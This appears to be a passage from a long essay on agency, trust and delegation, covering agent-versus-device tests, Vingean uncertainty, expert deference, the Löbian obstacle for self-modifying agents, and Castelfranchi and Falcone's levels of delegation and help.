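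A guide dog does better on these tests. It leads its handler round lampposts, prams and low branches, which look nothing alike and call for different movements. Their common feature is that she would otherwise have walked into them, so the dog meets Bennett's unity condition. It would presumably also adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, if the handler began praising it for stopping beside prams instead of going round them, it would probably learn to stop. The tests therefore support counting the dog as an agentive means, although if the airport moved to the other side of the city, the dog wouldn't change what it does until she gave it different commands.

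With a firm, it is hard to tell which agent one has found. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on what else the modeller includes. A model that contains only prices and profits may show one agent that sets prices to make a profit. If the modeller adds the managers' choices and bonuses, she may find several agents, none of whom cares much about profit. The method can also err by treating two agents with exactly the same goal as one. A supplier who wants to know whether the firm will buy less if he raises his price can probably treat it as a single agent, but if he is negotiating with its purchasing manager, he should consider her bonus.

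### Does it depend on who is asking?

If the supplier can reasonably count one agent where an employee would count several, agency may seem to depend more on the observer than on the thing observed. *Relative Abstracted Agency*, by the online writer Audere, accepts this and tries to measure agency relative to a particular observer. An amateur watching Magnus Carlsen play chess can predict little except that he will win, so she relies almost entirely on his goal. A stronger player can ask what she would do in his place, or look for particular weaknesses, as Garry Kasparov did when he offered the computer Deep Blue material to draw it into positions it played badly. A biologist predicts a jellyfish's behavior much as an engineer predicts a machine's, and an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate anything.

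Audere proposes measuring a target's agency relative to an observer who can ask one yes-or-no question, about either the target's goals or its physical state. The measure is the utility to her of the answer about goals divided by the utility of the answer about physical state. This ratio is below one for a rock but would be far above one for the traveller's driver, since learning whether he is trying to get her to her flight on time is more useful to her than learning the angle of his steering wheel.

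The ratio still needs a clear definition. A commenter asked how to separate questions about goals from questions about physical states, given that a driver's goals presumably depend on the state of his brain. The commenter also described a cat that can see food behind a glass wall and sits meowing at the glass instead of walking around it. The cat fails James's test as badly as the iron filings do, yet it plainly wants the food. Predicting its behavior requires knowing its limitations as well as its goal.

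*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure shows only how well a model fits a system. A mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so an observer cannot tell whether it wanted to. Even with ordinary cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, wants to eat it now or later, or only wants to stop being hungry.

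The missing cheese and the black hole are easier to answer, because every policy does equally well in those experiments and a different experiment might tell the two mice apart. It is harder to say exactly what the mouse wants, because one can always describe its goal more finely. But one can test any particular pair of descriptions by finding a case where the two goals would lead to different actions. A traveller who wonders whether her driver wants to get her to the airport or only wants the fare can consider what he would do if she paid in advance, without settling every finer question about his goal.

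Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system avoids the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, although they concede that the classifier's limitations may explain the result. The result is weak evidence that the networks did not differ, since someone could probably have told them apart by giving them examples of each task.

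Dennett offers a better reason to think that observers can be wrong about agency. He imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. They could calculate the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when he dials a number to order 500 shares in General Motors. But if they knew only the physics, they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that they would miss a real pattern. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is objective.

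Orseau and colleagues show that telling an agent from a device depends partly on how much computation the observer can use. Suppose she can consider every possible program as a device hypothesis, regardless of how long it takes to run. One of these programs will contain a complete planner, so she can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed length to the program. That added length limits how strong the evidence for "agent" can become, however long she watches. One remedy they consider is to penalise programs that need a lot of computation. This makes the agent hypothesis useful again, but specifically for observers with limited computation, such as human beings.

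A distinction that depends on what a user knows may be enough for her to decide how to act. Suppose the traveller in the closed vehicle sees another blocked road ahead. She can get out and take a train, which is worth 6 to her, or stay, which is worth 10 if the vehicle takes the shortest detour and 0 if it does not. After three such detours, the probability that it will take the shortest one again is about 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.25, or roughly 0.8, so staying is worth about 8 and she should stay. If she had seen no detours, staying would have been worth only about 3, and she should have got out.

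An engineer sitting beside her has read the manufacturer's table of detours and knows that this road is not in it, so he gets out. Both reasoned correctly from what they knew, but he is more likely to catch his flight. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

If we tell agents from devices by whether predicting them requires thinking about what they want, the distinction cannot settle what a user owes them. A Martian who could calculate a cab driver's every turn from physics might not need to think about what the driver wants, but would still have to pay him.

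## Relying on competence one does not understand

Few people who rely on a barometer or a mountain guide could explain how either works. Suppose a barometer has hung in a hotel lobby for years, and rain has usually followed when its needle pointed to "rain". A guest who knows nothing about air pressure can still rely on it, because tomorrow's weather will move the needle the same way yesterday's did. But it has proved reliable only at the hotel's altitude. If she carries it up a mountain, the needle will point to "rain" even in sunshine, because air pressure falls with height.

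She would not expect a guide to make that mistake. If he wants to get his party home dry and understands mountain weather, he will probably judge the sky sensibly even in a valley that is new to him. Knowing a delegate's goal and competence helps the user predict what he will do in new cases, while a device's track record supports predictions about similar ones. The inference from goal and competence is simplest to test when the user and the delegate want exactly the same thing and differ only in what they know. Even then the delegate can be hard to predict, and differing aims raise further problems.

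### What a known goal predicts

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new situation. They assume that the agent picks whatever it expects to work best and has learned exactly what each of its options does in a familiar setting. The observer, who knows all this too, must predict what the agent will do after something changes.

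In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called the tablet and the injection. Patients come in five equally common kinds, two of which naturally have blood pressure at a certain level. The tablet helps both of these kinds, while the injection helps only one. Each treatment also helps one of the other three kinds. Overall, the tablet helps three patients in five and the injection helps two in five.

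Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. Past results show how the treatments work for the two kinds of patient who were at that level anyway, but not how they would work for the other three. On one causal model of the disease, the tablet would now help four patients in five and the injection one, while on another, the tablet would help two and the injection four. Both models fit every past result, and the observer cannot tell which one the system has learned. She knows the system's goal and that it was fully competent before the change, yet she cannot predict which treatment it will prescribe.

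She can still narrow the range. The tablet will help at least the two kinds of patient it already helps at that level, and the injection can help at most four, because it has already failed with one. The system therefore cannot rate the tablet more than 0.4 worse than the injection, on a scale where 1 means that one treatment helps everyone and the other nobody. By the same reasoning, it cannot rate the tablet more than 0.8 better. Since the range from −0.4 to 0.8 includes zero, she cannot rule out either choice.

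Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule something out. If the agent knows nothing else about the individual case, she can be sure it will not choose option B when there is an option A for which

P(success and z, given A) − P(success and z, given B) > 1 − P(z)

Here z is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and the probabilities come from the familiar setting. A's lead in the cases the agent has already met must be larger than the share of cases it has not met. In the example, the lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is smaller than the unfamiliar share of 0.6. If nine patients in ten had already been at the new blood pressure, and the tablet had helped all nine while the injection had helped three, the lead would be 0.6 and the unfamiliar share 0.1. The observer could then be certain that the system would not prescribe the injection.

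If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice. Some information about the change may not help enough. When Bellot and colleagues moved their system to a group of older patients, 90% of whom were at the relevant blood pressure compared with 40% before, the range they could establish ran from −0.55 to 1. Experience of several settings narrows the range. An observer who is less sure of the agent's competence or goal has to widen it. For example, if the system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended one at least 90% of the time when a patient is well, the original range becomes −0.64 to 0.82.

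These limits are worst-case because they allow for any causal model that fits the data, however far-fetched. A pharmacologist would consider some of those models much more likely than others, and Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about what causes what can make the predictions more precise.

Their limits apply to an agent's choices, but often a user cares only about the result. The example also shows that to predict success in a new case, the user needs reason to think that the delegate's competence extends to it, perhaps because the delegate can run tests or recognise when a case is beyond his competence. If the first model is true but the system has learned the second, it will prescribe the injection believing that this will help four patients in five, when it will help only one in five. It will do this even though it wants the patients to recover and made no mistakes before the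 change.

### Knowing the destination but not the turns

The friend in Yudkowsky's airport example was competent in this sense, and his passenger could predict his destination but not his turns. Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. When we deal with an agent more capable than ourselves, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

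The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as such a character to know what the character would do next.

A passenger can be surer that her friend will get her to the airport than of which turns he will take. Suppose the trip has ten crossings, and at each one she thinks he is equally likely to turn or go straight on. If his replacement tossed a coin at every crossing, her prediction for each crossing would be the same, but she could no longer be confident of arriving, because there are 1,024 possible sequences and perhaps only a handful lead to the airport. She was confident in her friend because she expected his choices to combine into a route to the airport,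 and a list of probabilities for single crossings leaves this out.

Arbital makes the same point by comparing the chess computer Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves in that position. You would predict the same moves from both but expect very different results. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, because it has probably seen something you missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, you should expect to win sooner. Similarly, a passenger whose friend suddenly leaves the main road can conclude that there is probably a jam ahead, while a passenger of the coin-tosser learns nothing about the traffic.

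Suppose Bob thinks that Alice wants some cheese and knows everything he knows and more. He cannot tell which way she will go, but he expects her to do at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He hardly needs a separate account of her beliefs, because he does not think she is mistaken about anything. If she turns left, he concludes that the cheese is probably on the left.

The situation changes as Bob learns more. If he has seen somebody move the cheese while Alice was out of the room, her belief about where it is now differs from his, so he needs to keep track of it and will expect her to go to the wrong place. If he learns enough about her to calculate every step, he no longer needs to think about her beliefs or her goal, and the kind of agency he first saw in her vanishes. Most delegates are somewhere between these extremes. A driver knows the roads better than his passenger does,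 but she may know that her flight now leaves from another terminal.

Alice's agency is real even if Bob can calculate her every step, just as people's agency is real even if Dennett's Martians can predict them. She would still change her route if the cheese moved and she found out, so she still passes the causal test for an agent. The only change is that Bob no longer has a reason to rely on her judgement instead of his own.

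Vingean uncertainty also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, many people already know the best reply to every move, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better. A user can expect unpredictable success only in tasks where someone could do better than she would.

### Letting an expert's probabilities decide

Bob simply assumes that Alice knows better. Philosophers have tried to define what someone has to think about an expert before it makes sense to rely on the expert's opinions. A principle called Reflection gives the most natural answer. Let π be your own probabilities, and let P be the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Then for any claim q and any possible set of opinions ρ,

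π(q, given that P = ρ) = ρ(q)

One rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt their probabilities, so if you learn that an expert's probability for rain is 0.7, yours should become 0.7. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that this rule fails when experts are modest, meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to.

Suppose a stranded traveller wants to defer to whoever in the airport knows most about the weather. One candidate is a pilot, who gives a probability of 0.7 to being the best-informed person there. On the supposition that the pilot is the best informed, the traveller must give that claim a probability of 1. But Reflection requires her to adopt the pilot's opinions on that supposition, including the 0.7. She cannot do both, so she cannot follow Reflection while leaving open that the expert might be modest. Reflection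 is clearly too strict, since people often do well to rely on experts who have some doubts about themselves.

A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she was the expert. The pilot would then also be certain that she was the expert, so the conflict disappears.

Dorst and colleagues object that New Reflection also allows you to "defer" to someone who is always wrong. Imagine two possibilities that you think equally likely. Whichever is true, the expert gives it a probability of 0.2 and gives the other 0.8. New Reflection still allows you to defer to her because her opinions are different in each case. If she learned that they were the expert's opinions, she could work out which possibility was true and would correct herself. But nobody has told her, so she will act on the opinions she has.

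Suppose you can bet on a or on b, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If you choose for yourself, you expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If you let the expert choose, you are certain to lose 1, because she is an anti-expert who bets on b when a is true and on a when b is true. You could not detect this by comparing averages. She gives a a probability of 0.2 when a is true and 0.8 when b is true, so your best estimate of her probability for a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as your own.

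Dorst and colleagues therefore propose to define deference by decisions. You defer to an expert if, for every decision you might face, you would be at least as happy to have it made with her probabilities as with your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They then show that it is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

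An estimate of X here is its expected value, calculated in the same way as an expected utility. X might be tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres or the money you would make from a bet. If you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours must be high too, but the two need not match.

Total Trust excludes the anti-expert, because learning that her probability for a is at least 0.8 would make you certain that a is false. It allows modest experts, who are not certain which opinions are the expert's. Suppose you are again undecided between a and b, but the expert assigns probability 0.9 to a if a is true, and 0.8 to b if b is true. You cannot follow Reflection, because she is modest, but in either case she is closer to the truth than you are and would win the bet for you.

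The case of two options shows why the two conditions go together. Suppose you would choose Y and the expert might overrule you and choose X. She does so only if her estimate of X − Y is at least 0. By Total Trust, your own estimate of X − Y, given that she overrules you, is also at least 0, so you never expect to lose by letting her do so. Conversely, if Total Trust fails, there is some X for which your estimate is below t even given that hers is at least t. In a choice between X and a fixed payment slightly below t, she would take X whenever her estimate reached t, and you would expect to do better by taking the payment. The full proof extends the first half of this reasoning to any number of options.

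The condition has to cover every quantity, not just whether particular claims are true. Dorst had conjectured that a weaker principle about claims would be enough, but Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with the help of a computer. In it, you give three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and the expert might have any of three sets of opinions. A bet pays 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert would accept the bet whichever opinions she had, because she would expect to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6. By your probabilities, you would expect to lose 0.26. So you could follow the weaker principle and still not want her to decide.

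Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by any reasonable measure. But few experts deserve that much trust on every subject. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might rely on a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. When trust covers only some questions, it can differ from Reflection even if the expert has no doubts about herself.

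Take a forecaster who always gives the probability of rain as 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Suppose you expect the following over 100 days:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 8 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 |
| 0% | 36 | 0 |

You can trust a forecaster about rain without adopting her exact probabilities. Before hearing her forecast, you think the probability of rain is 0.4. If you learn only that her probability is at least 75%, yours becomes 36/48, or 0.75. If you learn that it is exactly 75%, yours becomes 28/40, or 0.7, because you think she is a little overconfident on days when she gives that forecast.

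Now suppose that someone offers you a bet that pays $28 if it rains tomorrow and costs you $72 if it does not. Anyone who gives rain a probability of p expects to gain 28p − 72(1 − p), or 100p − 72, and should accept only if p is above 0.72. Deciding without a forecast, you would expect to lose $32 by accepting, so you would decline and get nothing. If the forecaster decides for you, she will accept whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%:

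(36 × $28 − 12 × $72) / 100 = $1.44

You should therefore let her decide, even though you think she will sometimes make a mistake. Hearing her forecast first would be better still, because you could then decline on the 75% days, when you expect to lose $2, and accept on the 100% days, which is worth 8 × $28 / 100 = $2.24 on average. Someone who followed Reflection could not improve on her decisions this way, because they would adopt her forecast as their own opinion.

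In all these calculations the expert supplies the probabilities and the user supplies the utilities. A farmer who needs rain and a couple planning an outdoor wedding can both trust the same forecaster, because each applies her forecast to their own aims. A delegate who makes the decision himself also brings his own preferences to it. He may enjoy gambling, or dread being blamed for a loss. Total Trust establishes that his opinions are good enough to decide with, but it doesn't establish that he will use them for the user's purposes.

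### Approving a successor

Some users have to design their delegate rather than choose one. If a programmer could predict every move of a chess program without a machine's help, he could play as well as it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Whoever builds an agent more capable than himself must therefore approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. He can rely only on general claims, such as that a chess program will make moves it has found to improve its chances of winning.

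A reader of that entry objected that we could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by running its program by hand on paper. This is true in theory, but it would take far too long. The principle is about what a designer can foresee before he has to decide, so it needs to include a limit on time or computation.

In the strictest version of this problem, the designer is itself a reasoning system and acts only on what it can prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives the example of the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after its internal proof searcher has shown that the rewrite is worthwhile. A result in mathematical logic makes it surprisingly difficult for such a system to safely build a successor that follows the same rule.

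Let T be a formal system strong enough to describe its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By Löb's theorem, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, T can prove the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ itself. When φ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

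The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then φ", and suppose that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ". We can now reason within T. If T proves S, then it also proves that it proves S. From these two it proves φ, so φ is true by our supposition. This shows that if T proves S, then φ, which is S itself. So T proves S, and φ follows.

Now suppose that a designer who reasons in T is thinking of starting a successor that will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. By Vinge's principle, the designer cannot list the successor's actions and check them one at a time. It has to prove something general:

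for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe

All it knows about b is that the successor will have found a proof that b is safe. So for every b it has to prove

if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe

Suppose a designer reasons in a formal theory T and will approve a successor that also uses T only if it can prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the designer can prove this only for actions that T already proves safe. To prove it for every action, T would also have to prove that disastrous actions are safe, which would make its proofs worthless. So if T proves only truths, the designer cannot approve the successor, even though the successor reasons exactly as the designer does.

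The designer can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. For instance, suppose the designer reasons in Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The designer can then approve a successor that reasons in plain Peano arithmetic, because the axiom implies that whatever the successor proves is true. But that successor can only approve one with a weaker system still, so each generation can prove less than the one before, although the purpose was to build something more capable.

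*Escaping the Loebian obstacle* proposes that agents should believe their logic is sound, which they must do to act on its conclusions at all. They could then accept proofs from anyone who used the same logic. A reply points out that adding this belief creates a new and stronger system, which can prove that the old one is sound but not that it is sound itself. An agent using the new system can trust a delegate who uses the old one, so each delegate must still use a weaker system than the agent that trusts it.

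The problem comes from giving a subordinate general permission to act. If the subordinate gives the designer a proof that one action is safe, the designer can check each line and so prove it for itself. But *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that delegation requires the designer to affirm in advance every judgement the subordinate might make. It mentions forbidding the subordinate to act and using it only to find proofs. This is safe, but the subordinate is then an assistant, and the designer still has to approve every action.

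In other cases, Löb's theorem makes it easier for agents to rely on each other. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can find a proof that the other will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, a proof that they will cooperate would lead both to do so, so "if it is provable that they cooperate, then they cooperate" is a theorem. By Löb's theorem, they therefore cooperate. FairBots make the proved statement true by acting on the proof, whereas proving that a bridge is safe does not help hold it up.

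### Ways round the obstacle

The obstacle stops only agents that insist on proof. One group of repairs still requires proof but changes what the designer has to prove. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who first described the obstacle, gave two constructions for an endless sequence of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, each agent can justify starting the next, and none falls below a level of proving power fixed at the start.

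Other repairs use a puzzle in which a program can, at each step, accept or refuse a piece of chocolate and hand over to a successor. A good program always takes the chocolate and hands over only to good programs. If a program's rule is to hand over to any successor it can prove good, it cannot prove that it is good itself. To do so, it would have to prove that it never wrongly proves a chocolate-refusing program to be good, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

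*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a rule that avoids this. A program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor always takes the chocolate and will accept only programs that the program itself would have accepted. A copy passes easily because it obviously accepts the same programs as the original, and nobody has to prove that proofs are reliable. But a successor can never accept a program that its predecessor would have rejected, so a successor that was better at recognising good programs could not use that ability.

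A post from May 2025, *Working through a small tiling result*, takes another approach to the chocolate puzzle. The program proves that proofs of safety will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. The post describes the idea as old and the solution as likely to be brittle.

One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents who have strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something. This seems more realistic for people, who often cannot say whether they do. The proof of Löb's theorem relied on T being able to prove that it had proved S. An agent of this kind cannot always take the corresponding step, so the theorem no longer follows. But removing the theorem only removes an objection, and the agent still needs a positive reason to think that its successor's conclusions will be true.

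The more radical repair is to replace proof with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change how it will decide later. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI system.

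Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In their simplest result, an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers a plan that includes changing itself, because another plan would produce the same behaviour without the change. As they acknowledge, this isn't very satisfying, since the agent never has to rely on a decision it cannot foresee.

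Their main result concerns an agent that makes one decision at a time. The agent knows that its later decisions will follow the same rule as its present one, but not what they will be, just as Yudkowsky knew his friend's aim but not his turns. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given several assumptions, including that each modification can change only one later response and that the agent's separate decisions do not interfere with one another.

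The most doubtful assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its best later action accurately, or at least not too low, before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The passenger in the car does something similar when she puts a high probability on reaching the airport, but she needs only a rough estimate, while the theorem requires one as good as she could make after seeing the route.

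An unsigned research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption. It allows the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε, and proves that the agent can then prefer a modification by at most the same ε. It also shows that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks towards zero for an agent that learns from experience. One version of this result still assumes that the agent's decisions in different situations are statistically independent, while another requires the agent to keep exploring.

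*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also does not require certainty. Because no consistent system can fully certify its successor, the paper requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. It also mentions a second barrier. By Rice's theorem, a general result about the limits of computation, no algorithm can decide for every possible change to a program whether it would be an improvement.

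*Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with Demski and colleagues' approach, says that extremely few people are working on these problems. The results so far are about idealised agents, and Demski and colleagues describe their own as mathematical sketches.

An average error that shrinks with experience is reassuring only if the agent survives its early mistakes and can correct them. A passenger who takes the same cab every week can learn how good the driver is and switch if the driver keeps getting lost. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn this way about a modification that changes it permanently, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time. It would have to judge the change in advance, when its estimates might still be poor.

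## Delegation and how much freedom to leave

A passenger who takes the same cab every week also decides, on each ride, how much to leave to the driver. She can name only the airport, or she can dictate every turn. If she dictates the turns, she gets no benefit from his knowledge of the roads, but if she leaves the route to him, he may run up the fare.

### Waiting, prompting and asking

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers in Rome who wanted to describe cooperation among people and among computer programs in the same terms. In their broad sense, one agent delegates to another when she includes something he will do in her plan. They call the delegation weak, mild or strong, depending on how she gets him to do it.

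Suppose a woman wants to get into a park with a locked gate. The keeper unlocks it at seven every morning, so she turns up at seven. This is weak delegation, and the keeper need not know she exists. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, list what must be true of her. She wants the gate open, she believes the keeper can open it and will do so in time, and she would rather leave it to him than climb over. These conditions only make him someone she could rely on. She does rely on him once she plans on him opening the gate instead of opening it herself.

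The delegation is mild if she arrives at half past six and rattles the gate until the keeper comes out. She gets him to open it without asking him to, and he may do it only to stop the noise. The delegation is strong if she asks him the evening before to open the gate at six and he agrees.

In *Delegation and mental states*, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007) express the difference between waiting and rattling in a formal logic. The runner who waits thinks the keeper may open the gate whatever she does now. The runner who rattles thinks he will not open it unless she does something, and she does not expect the gate to open without him. They say that someone intends an outcome if she wants it, does not think she already has it, and believes it will not come about without her, so nobody can intend the sun to rise. They prove that the runner who rattles intends the keeper to open the gate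 and the runner who waits does not.

An automatic gate on a timer could replace the keeper only in the first case. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this because, at the most basic level, the thing one delegates to need not have a mind. The runner then needs to believe only that the gate will open, not that anyone intends to open it. If she opens the gate by pressing a button, she causes it to act, as in mild delegation, but she is operating an instrument because the button acts on a motor and not on a desire or belief. The gate also cannot agree to anything. A dog falls between the gate and the keeper, because its owner can induce it to fetch a ball by holding up a biscuit but cannot reach an explicit agreement with it.

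Weak delegation stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the definitions given earlier, the keeper who opens the gate at seven is an agentive means but not the runner's delegate, because the runner has given him no task. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, are stricter and hold that relying on someone is not delegation until you tell him you are relying on him. They also require that the delegator have the authority to permit the action and that it was previously forbidden. For example, a mechanic may not repair a car until its owner asks him to. They also describe delegation by order, as when a company president sends an employee to a press meeting, giving him a duty he cannot refuse.

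Requiring that the action was previously forbidden excludes too much. Anyone may water the plants in a shared office, so an employee who is going away lifts no ban when she asks a colleague to do it, but she has surely delegated the watering. The condition does fit the many cases in which the delegate gains a power as well as a task.

### Taking on someone else's goal

Strong delegation requires the delegate to adopt the user's goal. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, the delegate has the goal because the user has it, and only for as long as the user has it. If a keeper has agreed to open the gate for the runner at six, and she phones at half past five to say that she is ill, he no longer needs to open it at six. He will still open it at seven, because he does that for the public.

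Someone can adopt another person's goal without feeling any affection for them. The keeper may get up early for a tip, in which case serving her goal is a means to one of his own. Someone can also adopt a goal without being asked. A neighbour who takes in a parcel because it has started to rain has adopted the owner's goal, even though the owner knows nothing about it.

After an agreement, each side also has beliefs about the other. The runner and the keeper both believe that she wants the gate open, that he can and intends to open it for her, and that he has committed himself to her. She can therefore leave her ladder at home, and he knows she may have done so.

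Relying on a mind takes more beliefs than relying on a mechanism. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, express the degree of trust in an agent as a product, on the assumption that the factors are independent:

trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Each factor is the truster's degree of confidence in one belief. Suppose the runner's confidence is 0.9 that the lock is not frozen, 1 that the keeper can open it, 0.9 that he intends to come and 0.8 that he will not change his mind when the alarm rings. Her trust is 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Now suppose an automatic gate has the same kind of lock and a motor that works with probability 0.72. Her confidence in the gate does not depend on intention or persistence, so it is 0.9 × 0.72, which is also 0.648.

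The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the idea of trust adds nothing to those of probability and risk. He has a good case if the runner only has to decide whether to turn up tomorrow, because 0.648 is all she needs for that. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that she cannot learn from that number how to improve her chances. She would need an electrician for the gate, but might only need to phone the keeper the night before. Total Trust would not help her either, since it concerns the quality of the keeper's opinions and not whether he will get out of bed.

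### Fixed steps and open goals

A task is closed if the person delegating it fixes the steps, and open if she gives only the goal. The park's manager gives the keeper a closed task when she tells him to turn the key at six and push both gates back to their posts. She gives him an open task when she tells him to make sure that early runners can get in.

A task can also be open about when to act. "Switch on the lamps at half past four" is closed, and so is "switch them on when the light meter falls below this mark". "Switch them on when it gets too dark to run safely" is open, because the keeper has to decide what counts as too dark. An instrument can carry out the first two instructions, but not the third unless somebody first rewrites it as a measurable condition like the second.

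People leave tasks open partly to save trouble and partly because the delegate is more skilled. Falcone and Castelfranchi add a deeper reason: the user often cannot know what conditions will be when the task is done. The manager does not know on Monday whether snow will block the east gate on Thursday. Whoever takes on an open task therefore takes on further tasks, such as planning and choosing between alternatives. They also point out that no task is fully closed when an agent performs it, because he must at least adjust his own movements, as the keeper does when the key is stiff.

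When several people have open tasks, it may be that nobody knows the whole plan. A couple who hire a caterer and a band for their wedding do not know how the food will get there, and the caterer does not know when the band will set up. The plan can still work because somebody knows each part.

The user must also decide whether she, the delegate, a third person or nobody will check the work. This decision is separate from how much freedom the delegate has to choose the steps. The manager might let the keeper clear the snow however he likes but want a photograph of the open gate at six.

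According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, a user with too little confidence in a delegate specifies too much, which wastes his knowledge of local conditions and burdens him with checks and rules that get in his way. A user with too much confidence hands over decisions that the delegate cannot make. In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) write that the delegate may adjust his own autonomy because he disagrees with how far the user trusts him. For example, a new keeper whose manager tells him to "deal with the snow" may go back and ask her how.

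### Helping by doing something else

A delegate who has adopted the user's goal has a reason to depart from her instructions when following them would not serve that goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify such departures by comparing what the delegate does with what the user asked for.

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book her on the nine o'clock train because she has a meeting in another city at noon. If he books that train and does nothing else, he gives literal help. If he also reserves a seat on the way back, he gives over-help, which goes beyond the request without changing her plan. If he finds that the nine o'clock train is cancelled and books a coach that also arrives before noon, he gives critical help, because he achieves the result by other means. If he books the coach and also reserves a return seat, he gives critical over-help. If he instead learns that a colleague needs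 her at home that day, leaves the trip unbooked and moves the meeting to next week, he gives what Falcone and Castelfranchi call hyper-critical help. He neither performs the action nor achieves its intended result, but serves an interest she had not considered.

All of these departures can be useful because the user has limited knowledge when she makes a request. What she asks for may be impossible or pointless, or it may damage something else she cares about. A delegate who gives only literal help will let her make these mistakes.

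The same abilities make him less predictable. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a trade-off in which a more intelligent and autonomous delegate obeys less quickly and passively, and is more likely to produce something the user did not expect. Conflicts can arise even if he only wants to help her. The coach may ruin a part of her plan that he did not know about, such as meeting a client on the nine o'clock train. She may know that the coach is always late, or she may think that moving meetings is not his job. People usually settle these conflicts quickly, because the user can see that he meant well and often expected some initiative. They can be serious in organisations, where roles matter more.

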